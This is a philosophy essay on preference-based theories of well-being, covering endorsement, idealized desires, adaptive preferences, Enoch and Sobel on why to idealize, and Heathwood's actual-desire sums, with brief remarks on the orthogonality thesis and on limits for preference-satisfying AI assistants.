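Frankfurt later answered the regress by requiring a person to be satisfied with her higher-order desire. Sayre-McCord and Smith explain this as having no aversion to it at any higher level. Someone without such conflicts is wholehearted. This stops the regress because satisfaction is the absence of opposition, not another desire that would need support. The authority of endorsement then comes entirely from the person's psychology, as a preferentist would like. But an unopposed desire may still be arbitrary. The obedient wife meets the condition more easily if she has never questioned her upbringing than if she has begun to wonder about it, so more thorough training by her parents gives her approval more authority.

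Michael Bratman appeals to policies instead. As Sayre-McCord and Smith describe his view, a desire is a person's own when she has a policy of treating it as providing reasons in deliberation. A vengeful man might make it his policy to give his wish for revenge no weight in his decisions. Such a policy differs from a passing second-order wish because it organizes his decisions over months and years. Without something like it, he might forgive his brother on Monday and sue him on Tuesday. Policies can also settle choices between options that all seem worthwhile, a problem Bratman calls underdetermination. Someone who sees value in both music and medicine can decide to give more weight to one and plan her life around it.

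This is a better answer to Smith than Frankfurt's because it explains what a policy does that a stronger desire might not. The policy's authority comes partly from its role in the man's psychology and partly from norms of agency, such as the requirement that his plans fit together. These thin norms leave the content of his policies open. A wife could have a consistent policy of giving no weight to her wish to keep her wages, and that policy might organize her whole life.

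Sayre-McCord and Smith also ask whether someone can have a policy of treating a desire as providing reasons while believing that it provides none. If she can, they doubt that the policy makes the desire hers in any important sense. If she can't, they suspect that having the policy amounts to believing that the desire does provide reasons. Bratman was trying to avoid relying on that kind of judgment, and a preferentist has the same motive to avoid it.

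In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard argues that agency itself requires endorsement. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act, and once they have asked, they need an answer before they can act. They find one in what she calls a practical identity, a description under which a person values herself, such as being a doctor or somebody's friend. On her account, endorsement has authority over a stronger desire because a reflective agent can't decide what to do without it. But people can also value themselves under terrible descriptions. In reply to Korsgaard, G. A. Cohen described an idealized Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and finds real obligations in it.

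Korsgaard replies that we need practical identities because we are human, so anyone who takes one seriously must also value humanity, in others as well as in themselves. If so, Huck's principles conflict with a commitment he can't avoid, while his sympathy for Jim fits it. The argument would also give the obedient wife grounds to question a way of life in which only her husband's wishes matter. Both verdicts rest on a norm that binds everyone who acts, whatever they prefer. Sobel doubts that flawless deliberation would remove immoral desires, since immorality seems "mean and selfish not necessarily incoherent", and the Mafioso may fully understand that his victims are human too.

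Fritz McDonald objects that Korsgaard's approach leaves too little room for responsibility for wrong or imprudent acts, and suggests that Kantians consider Frankfurt's account of responsibility instead. For example, a man who endorses saving for retirement but spends the money on a boat has still acted, and he chose the boat. If acting always meant following a reason he endorsed, it would be hard to say what he did wrong.

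Valerie Tiberius gives up the idea that endorsement should overrule everything else. In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, she sets out a value fulfilment theory of well-being. On her account, a person fully values something when her emotions and motivations toward it fit together and she takes it to matter to how her life goes. A mother who values being a parent plans time with her child, enjoys it, is disappointed to miss a ballet recital, and thinks about how well she is doing as a parent when she considers how her life is going. A person's life goes well to the extent that she pursues and fulfils values that suit her emotions, that she can realize together, and that she sees as making her life go well.

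Huck is less of a problem for this theory. His principles conflict with his affection, his guilt about betraying Jim and most of his actions, so they fit him badly. The obedient wife's case depends on what else she cares about. If obedience leaves her miserable and cuts her off from friends she values, she has reason to revise her commitment to it. If it suits her temperament and she has learned to value little else, the theory provides no obvious grounds for objecting to her life. Tiberius also accepts that several lives may be roughly equally good for someone, which is a modest concession given the trouble full-information theories had in ranking them all.

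The authority here comes from the person's values and a norm about fulfilling them together. Tiberius applies this norm to someone with anorexia who wants above all to be thin. That value conflicts with her health, and even with staying alive, which she must do to fulfil any value at all. Tiberius thinks we can therefore criticize her priorities without imposing a value from outside. This argument works well if she also cares about her health, her friends or her future, as most people with anorexia presumably do.

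Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent anorexic who, in Sobel's summary, can't stand being plump enough to stay alive. Tiberius could say that by starving himself he gives up many years in which he might have come to value other things and succeeded at them. But he doesn't value those things now, and he doesn't want to become someone who would. The theory can count those possible future values in favour of his eating only if it assumes that a long life with many fulfilled values would be better for him than the short one he wants, and he rejects that assumption.

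## Preferences that survive information and reflection

Gibbard imagines an anorexic who knows that he will starve, approves of his wish to be thin, and wants nothing else enough to make him hesitate. More information would not change his mind, and reflection would uncover no reservations. Most people who starve themselves are not like this. But if such a person is possible, then neither informing people nor counting only the desires they endorse will remove every preference that critics of preferentism object to.

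### People who have made no mistake

The man who counts blades of grass is the best-known character of this kind. Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, describes him in more detail than most later writers do. The man counts the grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns, enjoys nothing else, and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls would first look for another explanation, such as a neurosis that makes the man avoid company. If there is none and he can't feasibly be changed, Rawls concludes that counting grass is good for him.

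Critics now use the example of the grass counter against theories like Rawls's. Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, finds this surprising, because Rawls invented the example to defend his own theory. Rawls thought that people generally prefer activities that use more of their abilities, which he called the Aristotelian Principle. For example, people who can play both chess and draughts tend to prefer chess. The grass counter is an exception to this principle, and Rawls wanted to show that his definition of a person's good would still apply to someone like that.

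Gibbard also imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, who, like the Roman emperor, wants to torture people for fun. He knows what his victims feel, reasons flawlessly and cares about nothing that his cruelty would damage.

Derek Parfit describes a man with Future Tuesday Indifference. He cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about those of a future Tuesday, even though he doesn't believe that pain hurts less on Tuesdays. In the passage that *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* quotes, he always prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day.

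Adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to poor options, are much more common. Suppose the obedient wife learns what other women earn, that the law would let her keep her wages, and how deliberately her parents taught her to defer. She may still think that a good wife hands her wages over. Anita Superson argues in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005) that the usual tests, which require full information and the absence of psychosis, do not exclude such desires. Some deprived people do want more once they learn what others have. But some stopped wanting what they can't get long ago, and hearing about it again may only convince them that they were wise to stop.

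The cases of Caligula and the obedient wife raise different objections. Caligula's preference harms other people, so a preferentist can treat it like the shopkeeper's wish for his rival's ruin and say that satisfying it is good for Caligula but morally bad. Bruckner says the same about someone who wants to push pedestrians in front of buses. The complaint about the wife is that she is badly off when she hands over her wages, not that she wrongs anyone, and a theory of her good is supposed to get that right.

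### The dilemma

These cases support an argument against idealization:

1. Some people have cruel, pointless, self-destructive or servile preferences that they would keep if they knew all the facts, reasoned without error and had consistent attitudes.
2. An idealization is either thin, requiring only facts, logic and consistency, or thick, also requiring evaluative qualities such as wisdom, empathy or self-respect.
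3. Thin idealization leaves these preferences in place.
4. Thick idealization removes them only by applying a standard of what people ought to want, and that standard does not come from their own preferences.
5. So idealization either leaves these preferences in place or relies on a standard that people's preferences don't supply.

The first premise is hard to deny for anyone who accepts an argument from G. E. Moore, which Gibbard (2007) finds powerful in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*. Two people could agree on all the facts of empirical science and still disagree about whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. The one who is wrong need not have missed a natural fact, confused a concept or made a logical error. If facts and logic can't settle what is worth wanting, it would be surprising if they always settled what people want.

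Superson's remedy illustrates the fourth premise. She supplements the informed-desire tests with a Kantian condition, under which a deformed desire is irrational for an agent who appreciates her equal worth. This rules out the wife's wish to obey her husband, at least if she obeys because she thinks her interests count for less than his. Many readers will think the condition correct, but the wife doesn't accept it, and nothing she wants commits her to accepting it unless some argument like Korsgaard's succeeds.

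Preferences matter even if a preferentist adds such a condition. A woman who appreciates her equal worth still has to choose between music and medicine, and her preferences can settle that choice. But the preferentist can no longer say that the woman's good depends only on what she would want.

### Conditions that are neither thin nor thick

The second premise is false as it stands. In *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, Sobel (2016) mentions a rule that would count only the desires people have on Tuesdays, or while wearing a hat. The rule isn't required by logic and doesn't favour any particular aim, so it is neither thin nor thick. Nobody would propose it. Sobel thinks a good procedure should bring out what a person genuinely cares about, and that learning what a thing is really like does this but putting on a hat does not. But the grass counter genuinely cares about counting grass, so a procedure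 that meets Sobel's standard will leave his preference unchanged.

Julia Markovits has a more ambitious proposal, which Sobel discusses at length. She thinks that rationality requires a person's ends to support one another, because valuing unrelated things without explaining why they matter is arbitrary and dogmatic. She thinks the best explanation is that things matter because they matter to people, and people matter. Since other people matter for the same reason, their ends must count too. If she is right, Caligula's outlook is incoherent, and we can criticize it without first assuming that cruelty is bad.

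Sobel replies that "incoherent" can mean either contradictory or untidy. Having many unrelated ends may be untidy, but it isn't contradictory. Caligula can also explain his reasons tidily by saying that whatever people value after proper deliberation gives them, though not necessarily anyone else, reason to pursue it. This principle applies equally to his victims, who have reason to escape, but it gives him no reason to stop. And an emperor with only one aim has more unified ends than most decent people, who care about things as different as their children, their gardens and a football club.

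Bruckner suggests a milder condition. A desire counts towards someone's well-being only if she could explain what she sees in its object in terms that people without the desire could understand. "I was brought up that way" is not enough, because it explains only where the desire came from. A cult member who wants to drink poison because the leader said so also fails the condition, since only other members would see that as a reason. The grass counter meets it if he can say that counting is soothing, like walking on a beach.

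This deals with urges that mean nothing to the person who has them. It seems too strict about people who are merely inarticulate, such as someone who loves a piece of music and can't say why. It is also undemanding about content. Gibbard reports the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that people mostly reach moral conclusions by emotional intuition and then construct justifications for them. If people do the same with their desires, most will find something to say. Caligula can say that screams delight him, which is horrible but easy to understand. The wife can say that obedience keeps the peace at home. A stricter audience might reject both answers, but only by applying its own view of what is worth wanting.

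### Would the desires fade, or would everyone agree?

Brandt denied the first premise, at least for many of the desires critics have in mind, because he expected cognitive psychotherapy to extinguish them. He may well be right about many actual people. If the grass counter took up counting to avoid company, pleasant experiences of company could cure him. But Bruckner points out that philosophers usually imagine people with quirky desires as valuing something the rest of us don't, not as having missed a fact or made a mistake. Facts alone would then give them no reason to change.

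Michael Smith made a much stronger claim in *The Moral Problem* (1994), that fully rational people would all converge on the same desires. Sobel (1999) explains in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that Smith's fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, imagines the options adequately, and makes no mistake about means and ends. The person is also free from depression and apathy and wants their desires to be coherent and justified. None of these conditions mentions cruelty, but if everyone who met them came to oppose it, a fully rational Caligula would be impossible, and preferentists could exclude his preference without adding a condition about what people may want.

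Smith allows for differences in taste by counting a person's tastes as part of their circumstances. A beer drinker can then agree that he would have a reason to go to the wine bar if he preferred wine. Sobel admires this solution but argues that it works only for tastes. Gibbard had contrasted his dislike of spinach with his opposition to cruelty. He is willing to eat spinach in any situation where he likes it, but he wants not to be cruel even in a situation where he would want to be. Preferences of the second sort are ideals, and they needn't be moral. For example, some people want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring how they look.

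Full convergence would therefore require rational people to agree about which of their preferences are mere tastes and to share all their ideals. Caligula could hold cruelty as an ideal as well as a taste. He might now want to go on torturing people even if he later lost his taste for it, much as a lapsing athlete wants to keep training.

Smith argues from history that moral argument tends to produce agreement and has helped to end disputes that once looked hopeless. Sobel doubts that this is much evidence that facts and logic produce agreement. People have often come to agree because the arguments were bad but persuasive, because one side was in no position to object, or because both sides already shared a religion and a moral vocabulary. Smith would need examples of people from radically different cultures who came to agree because they were informed and reasoned well. Sobel also observes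 that if only actual people counted, we could make ourselves right by killing everyone who disagreed. Smith's claim is therefore about all possible rational agents, and even these examples would not be quite enough to support it.

Smith could guarantee convergence by saying that nobody who still wants to torture people has finished deliberating properly. Sobel notes that proper deliberation would then mean deliberation that reaches approved conclusions, which is thick idealization again. Smith also held that there are no reasons for action unless fully rational agents converge. If so, a single incorrigible Caligula, even a merely possible one, could leave everyone else without a reason to avoid pain, an implication Sobel finds hard to take seriously.

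In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) now thinks his book *The Moral Problem* was wrong about what makes intrinsic desires open to rational criticism. He looks for a better answer in the metaphysics of agency, or what it is to be an agent. He would have to show that Caligula's desires conflict with something in agency itself, although Caligula seems to act as effectively as anyone.

Hopes of convergence also appear in arguments about AI. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent could combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* uses Parfit's man to cast doubt on this, arguing that if he were fully rational, he would recognize that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. Perhaps a machine vastly more intelligent than any human would likewise give up foolish goals. But the man can recognize that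 Tuesday's pain matters as much as Wednesday's only if that is already true, whatever he prefers. A preferentist can't appeal to a fact that is independent of his preferences in this way.

### Accepting the odd verdicts

Mark Lukas, whom Bruckner discusses, goes further than Rawls and counts every desire, even a desire that the number of atoms in the universe be prime. He thinks this result is tolerable because one desire among thousands makes a negligible difference to how well someone's life goes. Bruckner replies that this won't work for the grass counter, who organizes his whole life around counting grass.

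Sharon Street, a constructivist, has defended similar verdicts about reasons for action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines constructivism as the view that no normative facts hold independently of what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions of choice. On Street's version, a person's reasons depend on what that person already values. Critics offer Caligula and Parfit's man as counterexamples. As Bruckner summarizes her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Street answers that once we fill in the details, either these people do have the reasons in question or we can't really conceive of them.

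How we should judge Parfit's man depends on the details of his case. Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out Street's two readings of it. On the first, which Parfit's own wording implies, the man stops being indifferent when Tuesday arrives. He books an agonizing operation for Tuesday and bitterly regrets it when the day begins at midnight. Street points out that his earlier and later selves are then in conflict, almost like different people. A preferentist can criticize the booking without any outside standard, because the man himself objects to it on the day. It remains unclear, though, how much that objection should count against what he wants for the rest of the week.

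On the other reading, he is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even on Tuesday. Street imagines a creature called Indy, who undergoes a weekly psychological change that leaves him as detached from pain as a Buddhist monk on hot coals. Indy may feel pain on Tuesdays, but he doesn't suffer from it in the usual way, so it seems sensible of him to book the operation for a Tuesday.

Chappell objects that Indy isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, because he doesn't suffer on them. To isolate the preference, Chappell offers Indy a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday. The Tuesday suffering would come from a machine that also makes him believe it is Wednesday, so his usual detachment can't prevent the suffering. If he chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as he first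 seemed.

Correcting the man's beliefs makes this case worse for a preferentist. During the experience, he desperately wants it to stop, but only because he mistakenly thinks it is Wednesday. He wouldn't mind if he knew what day it was, so a full-information theory would discount his one preference that seems plainly sane. The obvious remedy is a rule against arbitrary distinctions, but applying it takes more than consistency. People also care more about their own children than about strangers, and more about next week than about the distant future. We need a view about what matters to say that the day of the week is arbitrary and parenthood is not.

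In the dissertation *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, which defends a modified version of Street's approach, Barros (2019) argues that the approach can also handle Caligula. Critics suspect that if Caligula's values give him a reason to torture, those of us who deny that he has one are just talking about something else. Barros appeals to non-indexical contextualism, on which people with different values can assert and deny the same claim, even though its truth depends on the values in play. So we can genuinely disagree with Caligula. This is a useful result about moral language, but it doesn't affect what a preferentist must say about Caligula's good, which depends on his values, not ours.

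### How the preference came about

The obedient wife's upbringing seems to be a large part of what is wrong with her preference. John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) bases a test of autonomy on this thought, and preferentists can borrow it for well-being. A desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development when she attended to how it came about, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her ability to reflect on the process must also be unimpaired, and she must be minimally rational and not deceive herself.

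The test falls between thin and thick, since it requires more than facts, logic and consistency but doesn't specify which desires are acceptable. It gives the right result in some important cases. Someone who discovered that subliminal advertising had made her want a gadget would probably be indignant, so her desire would not count. If a cult keeps its recruits exhausted and isolated until they want to stay, their desire to stay also fails the test, because people in that state can't reflect properly.

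The wife's case is harder because her parents didn't drug or starve her. They praised her for giving way and scolded her for being selfish, which is also how parents teach children to share. If she looks back on this with gratitude, her wish to obey passes the test. A critic will say that her upbringing produced this gratitude and impaired her ability to reflect on whether to obey. But everyone judges their upbringing with attitudes that it helped to form. To show that learning to obey impairs a child's judgment in a way that learning to share does not, the critic needs some measure of good judgment besides the conclusions people reach. If the only evidence against the wife's judgment is that she approves of obedience, the critic has used the requirement of unimpaired reflection to add a standard about obedience to the test.

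A desire's history can also be a poor guide to what is good for someone. A pianist whose father bullied her into practising may resent every hour of that practice and still love playing. Her desire to play fails Christman's test because she resists how it developed, yet playing seems to be one of the best things in her life. Caligula's desire to be cruel could pass the test, since he may have had a happy childhood and developed the desire by himself.

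If the wife's wish to obey fails the test, the theory still needs an account of what would be good for her. Her parents may also have shaped all her other settled preferences. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues against using autonomy or any other idealizing condition to erase or replace adaptive attitudes. He thinks a theory based on people's actual attitudes can explain why their well-being shouldn't be limited to getting what they have adapted to want.

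### Leaving cruelty to justice

Rawls observes that we can call someone a good assassin without approving of assassination, and he thinks the definition of a person's good should be morally neutral in the same way. He says that rationality alone is not an adequate basis for the concept of right. He derives principles of justice separately, from a choice made under fair conditions. On his view, people's plans of life must respect these principles, so Caligula may not torture anyone, however good it would be for him.

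Harsanyi excluded malicious preferences from the utilitarian total, whereas Rawls limits only what people may do. Rawls's limit, like Harsanyi's exclusion, comes from a moral principle, but this is not a problem for preferentism about well-being, which does not claim that everything good for a person is permissible.

Justice is much less help with people who harm only themselves. The grass counter and the anorexic violate nobody's rights. In the wife's case, laws that give husbands control of their wives' wages may be unjust, and justice may require that girls go to school and that women be able to leave. But a woman who has all these protections can still prefer to obey, and principles about what others owe her do not show that obeying is bad for her.

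The designer of an AI system can't leave the problem of Caligula to another theory, because a system that simply satisfied his informed preferences would help him torture people. Counting his victims' preferences as well only partly solves the problem. One victim's preference might outweigh one sadist's, but if we add up preferences without restriction, the preferences of enough sadists could outweigh the victim's. The designer therefore needs some limit on what the system will do for anyone.

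Such a limit would not settle what an assistant should do if the obedient wife asked it to arrange for her wages to go straight to her husband. It could check that nobody was pressuring her, tell her what she would be giving up, and make the arrangement easy to reverse. These precautions would protect her if she was less sure than she seemed. If she has thought it through, she will still ask the assistant to go ahead after hearing what she would lose.

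## Why idealize at all, and whether actual preferences suffice

The obedient wife would go on handing over her wages however much she learned. Her informed preferences therefore raise the same doubts as her actual ones, which raises the question of why preferentists appeal to informed preferences at all. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, argues that preferentists cannot give the obvious answer, that information improves preferences, because on their theory there is nothing for the improved preferences to be more accurate about.

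### Repairing a watch

Changing the battery or cleaning the mechanism can make a watch more accurate because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. Enoch imagines that it did. If the reading of his watch determined the time, then "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading", and the watch could never be slow. A new battery might change the time, but it couldn't make the watch more accurate.

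Giving people information before consulting their preferences seems to be a way of making those preferences more accurate. This makes sense if preferences are evidence of a good that exists independently of them, as Hausman and McPherson think. But preferentists hold that preferences make things good, so it is unclear how an uninformed preference could be inaccurate.

Enoch considers other reasons preferentists might give for idealizing. One is that idealization gives better verdicts about cases like the cherry pie. He grants, for the sake of argument, that all its verdicts are correct. He still finds this insufficient, because many theories could in principle fit the same cases, and we would need some further reason to believe one of them.

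Preferentists might also appeal to ordinary practice. As Lewis pointed out, people who aren't sure whether something would be good for them try to imagine it better. Enoch agrees, but he thinks most people assume, perhaps wrongly, that some things are good whatever anyone wants, and that imagining things vividly helps to detect which ones. On that assumption, the practice supports only treating informed preferences as evidence of what is good.

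A preferentist could reply that ordinary thinking about value is confused and ought to change. Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't refute a revisionary theory of this kind, on which we would keep trusting informed preferences but stop believing that they detect anything. Sobel points out that this is a large concession, since Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton all offered their theories in roughly this spirit. But once revisionary theorists give up the belief that informed preferences detect something, they need a new reason to care whether preferences are informed.

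Enoch also thinks that preferentists should start from actual preferences. Preferentists say that a person's good must suit or engage that person, and he takes this to mean the actual person, not a better-informed version of them. He thinks this rationale supports counting actual preferences rather than idealized ones, even though counting actual preferences gives what he considers hopeless results.

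### Tasting ice cream

Sobel doubts that preferentists have rigged their theories to get the verdicts they want. Critics often complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would prefer, and anyone who wanted to rig the result would surely have chosen a more predictable procedure.

He compares idealization to a test of which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The testers let her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each one, and vary the order in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first taste. They can also run the test double-blind. Each precaution makes sense without anyone knowing in advance what her favourite flavour is or ought to be.

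The test can be more or less accurate about what each flavour tastes like to her, but that is not a fact about value. Sobel thinks information plays the same part when people compare jobs or marriages, because it gives them an accurate impression of what each would be like. He can therefore agree with Enoch that an improvement must be an improvement at something, but deny that this has to be a good that exists independently of preferences.

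Sobel argues that an accurate impression gives a preference more authority because a desire based on a false impression is, in a sense, not for the thing itself. Suppose a woman longs to marry her high school sweetheart but is wrong about what the marriage would be like. She longs for the marriage she imagines, and if she marries him she will get a different one. In cases like this, people often say afterwards that they didn't really want what they got. Sobel accepts that, in the everyday sense of "want", she does want to marry him. But he thinks desires that respond to what their objects are like form a natural group, so a preferentist can favour them without being arbitrary.

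Sobel mentions another possible reason to idealize, in the spirit of Hume. On this view, we use reason to discover what is true, and desires can't be true or false, so reasoning can't improve a desire that someone forms knowing all the facts. Sobel sets this aside as further from what most preferentists had in mind. Williams asked only that people have no false beliefs, and Lewis only that they imagine things accurately. Hallvard Lillehammer objects that an argument of this sort relies on norms of rationality, which is awkward for theorists who hoped to explain value without such norms.

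Sobel also denies that a person's good must depend on their actual preferences to suit them. A visitor who asks the locals where to eat doesn't regard the preference she forms after hearing their answer as alien. Parents who tell a child "try it, you might like it" are appealing to the child's own tastes, even though the child doesn't want the food yet. Some actual desires also feel alien to the people who have them, as the smoker's craving does, so a theory that counts every actual desire isn't guaranteed to suit them either.

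These examples work because the visitor and the child will be much the same people after dinner. The novelist has more reason to distrust an advisor who no longer cares about novels. But Sobel only has to show that some informed preferences suit people at least as well as their actual ones, and he seems to have done that.

### Why the toothpaste matters

Enoch, in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, replied that preferentists still owe an explanation of why they privilege some responses over others. In the ice cream test, for example, a person could also form an accurate impression of how vanilla tastes just after she has brushed her teeth. The testers exclude the toothpaste because they want to know what she will enjoy on an ordinary evening. If so, their precautions help them predict how much she will actually like each flavour when she eats it.

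A referee suggested something close to this to Sobel. Perhaps the taster wanted an enjoyable flavour all along, and the test only tells her which one it is. Donald Hubin has a similar theory, on which only what people actually want for its own sake counts. If someone is disappointed when she gets what she thought she wanted, that is a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. Sobel answers that Enoch can't use this suggestion against him, because Enoch has the same complaint about Hubin, who must explain why some actual desires count and others don't. That is a fair point about Enoch, but it doesn't help to show that informed preferences make anything good, since on the referee's suggestion they only help people find what satisfies the desires they already have.

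Sobel's argument also supports only one of the usual conditions. It explains why people should know what their options would be like, but not why they should be calm or consistent, or care about the distant future. Sobel accepts that idealization loses this rationale wherever nobody could have an accurate impression of every option, as he had himself argued in 1994. (For example, nobody can find out what several different first kisses would be like by trying them all.)

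### Coloured light and garish wallpaper

The philosopher Marko Jurjako defends idealization by comparing value with colour. Suppose that to be red is just to look red to people. A white wall looks red under a red bulb, but nobody concludes that the bulb has turned it red. People defer to how things look in daylight to those with normal eyesight, although on this theory the wall has no colour independent of how it looks. So it can make sense to improve the conditions under which people respond to something even if their responses determine the facts. Jurjako adds that ordinary talk about reasons assumes only that people can make mistakes about them. The red bulb shows how someone could be mistaken about something that depends on human responses, so ordinary talk need not commit anyone to the independent values that Enoch finds in it.

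This seems to show that the watch argument proves too much in its general form. But it gives full-information theories only limited help, because people already do most of their looking in daylight, while no one has ever experienced anything like full information. For preferences, the closest equivalent to daylight would be an ordinary day on which a person was sober, rested and reasonably well informed. That standard would exclude the squash player's rage, but it would also treat the obedient wife's everyday views as authoritative. Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, objects that Jurjako doesn't need idealized agents, because a simpler theory based on people's desires can solve the problem that led him to them.

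In *Fittingness and Idealization*, Kauppinen thinks that Sobel has justified at most one aspect of one kind of idealization, since knowing exactly what an option would be like has no bearing on who deserves moral admiration. Kauppinen draws his own justification from Hume and Adam Smith. On his account, people who act on whatever they happen to want run into what they themselves consider trouble, such as ill health, garish wallpaper or a broken marriage, and they learn to trust some of their reactions and discount others. A point of view is ideal if adopting it is the most reliable way to avoid a certain kind of trouble. Impartial sympathy helps people with competing aims get along. Someone who keeps choosing drinks that don't quench his thirst has a different problem, and needs to gather information, consider what he will want later and make his aims more coherent.

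On Kauppinen's account, people correct their preferences to avoid trouble, which doesn't require assuming that anything is good independently of what they want. But what counts as trouble depends on what they actually want, now or later. If information is valuable because it helps people avoid outcomes they don't want, then their actual desires already determine how well they are doing, and their informed preferences are a good guide to satisfying those desires. It is also unclear why anyone should aim at full information when, for example, reading the label would be enough to avoid a bad drink. The account also gives an obedient wife no reason to correct her preferences if obedience has caused her no trouble as she sees it.

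In a talk at the University of Michigan, Dale Dorsey argued that critics and defenders have both overlooked how different the roles of idealization can be. He thinks that subjectivism, the wider family of theories on which people's own attitudes make things good for them, requires idealization, but of a different kind from the one most subjectivists suppose. A man might believe that he should always protect his friends and that he should never lie, without noticing that these can conflict. If he learned everything there is to know about friendship and lying, he might end up with quite a different outlook. Pointing out the conflict and letting him resolve it would be more like finding out what his outlook is. This second kind of idealization is easy to justify, because we can't apply a theory based on people's outlooks without knowing what they are. But the cherry pie eater still wouldn't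 learn about the allergy, and the wife's outlook would stay the same, since she has no such conflict to resolve.

Enoch and Sobel both appeal to the thought that a person's good must suit that person. *Why Be a Subjectivist about Wellbeing?* (2022) argues that nobody has stated this thought in a way that supports subjectivism. A good statement would have to be explicit, be distinct from subjectivism itself, and exclude rival theories. These requirements are hard to meet together. If the thought is that nothing benefits people unless they have some positive attitude towards it, then someone who believes that knowledge is objectively valuable, but benefits only people who enjoy having it, could agree. If the thought is that people's attitudes alone make things good for them, it excludes this rival view, but only by restating subjectivism. Words like "fit" and "alien" seem to avoid both problems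 only when their meaning is left unclear.

If the thought is this vague, it can't settle whether a person's good must suit them as they are or as they would be if informed. Sobel has since given it a smaller role. He and Steven Wall (2020) favour a hybrid account of well-being with subjective and objective components, on which resonance matters but isn't strictly required for every benefit.

### Adding up what people actually want

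Enoch and most of his opponents agree that a theory based on actual preferences would have unacceptable implications. In *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Murphy (1999) disagrees and rejects two reasons for replacing people's actual desires with informed ones.

One reason to idealize preferences is that people want things because of false beliefs. Murphy thinks the simple theory, which relies on actual desires, already has a principled way to deal with this. Suppose a pilgrim longs to touch a bone because she believes it belonged to a saint, when it came from a pig. She wants, for its own sake, to touch a relic of the saint, and touching a pig's bone doesn't give her that. The other reason is the claim that a desire counts for less if a false belief caused it, which Murphy denies. A man might take up the cello because he wrongly thinks his grandfather played it, and then come to love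 it. His mistake doesn't seem to make playing any less good for him.

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, shows in more detail how far actual desires can go. The theory he defends has four parts:

- Only basic desires count, meaning desires for things for their own sake. Someone who turns on a CD player in order to hear the Pixies benefits from hearing them, and gets no extra benefit from having turned it on.
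- A desire counts as satisfied only while the person has it and is getting what they want. Fame that arrives after someone has stopped wanting it does them no good.
- Satisfying a desire is good for a person in proportion to its strength, and frustrating it is bad in the same proportion.
- A person's well-being over a life is the sum of all these amounts.

If $s_i$ is the strength of a satisfied desire and $f_j$ the strength of a frustrated one, the well-being in a life $L$ is

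$$W(L) = \sum_i s_i - \sum_j f_j$$

Heathwood then distinguishes what is bad in itself from what is bad all things considered, given everything it leads to. On this theory, satisfying a desire is never bad in itself, but it can easily be bad all things considered. In the case of the doomed marriage, suppose the woman's wish to marry her sweetheart has a strength of 3, and the marriage frustrates her later desires for affection (4), a peaceful home (4) and time with her friends (2). If she doesn't marry him, her wish goes unfulfilled, and the two lives are otherwise the same.

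| | She marries him | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to marry him | +3 | −3 |
| Later desires | −10 | 0 |
| Total | −7 | −3 |

Marrying him leaves her worse off by 4, although it gives her what she wanted. Every desire in the table is one that she actually has in the life in question. More information before the wedding would have helped her, but what she would have wanted with that information is not part of the calculation. In general, if the later frustrations add up to $F$, marrying him is worse for her when $3 - F < -3$, that is, when $F > 6$. Heathwood measures strength at each moment, so the figures are totals over time. If her disappointment at not marrying him faded within a month, it would count for less than 3 against that life, and the marriage would be even worse by comparison.

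A critic might object that getting something one wants only out of ignorance isn't good even in itself. Heathwood answers with a thirsty man who drinks from a river without knowing that it is polluted. The few minutes after he drinks, before he falls ill, are clearly better for him than the same minutes spent longing for water. Likewise, a man who was going to die straight after his dental appointment, whatever he did, would be better off skipping the drilling.

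Actualism can also explain why pineapple would be good for someone who has never wanted it. Once she tries it and loves it, she wants the taste she is having, and that desire counts. Eden Lin, who has argued that subjectivists needn't idealize, similarly holds that the attitudes that matter are those a person has in the life in which she gets the thing. Sobel used the doomed marriage and the pineapple to show why preferentists need informed desires, but Heathwood and Lin can account for both examples without appealing to informed desires.

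The calculation does need a unit of strength that stays the same throughout a life, which is no easier to find for actual preferences than for informed ones. Some desires can also leave the total with no consistent value. A guilt-ridden man might want, with a strength of 6, to have a total below zero, while his other desires add up to −4. If his total is below zero, his wish is satisfied, which adds 6 and raises the total to 2. If it isn't, his wish is frustrated, which subtracts 6 and lowers the total to −10. Heathwood mentions a milder case, a man who takes a miserable job to punish himself, which is much easier to handle because the job frustrates many of his other desires.

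### What the sums leave out

With the sums, a preferentist can answer the objection about ignorance at least as well as with idealization. The sums also give a clear result for the woman who has come to dread her birthday skydive, because jumping would satisfy nothing, however long she used to want it. They don't help the person choosing between democracy and material security. If that person's preferences really have a gap, there are no figures to add up.

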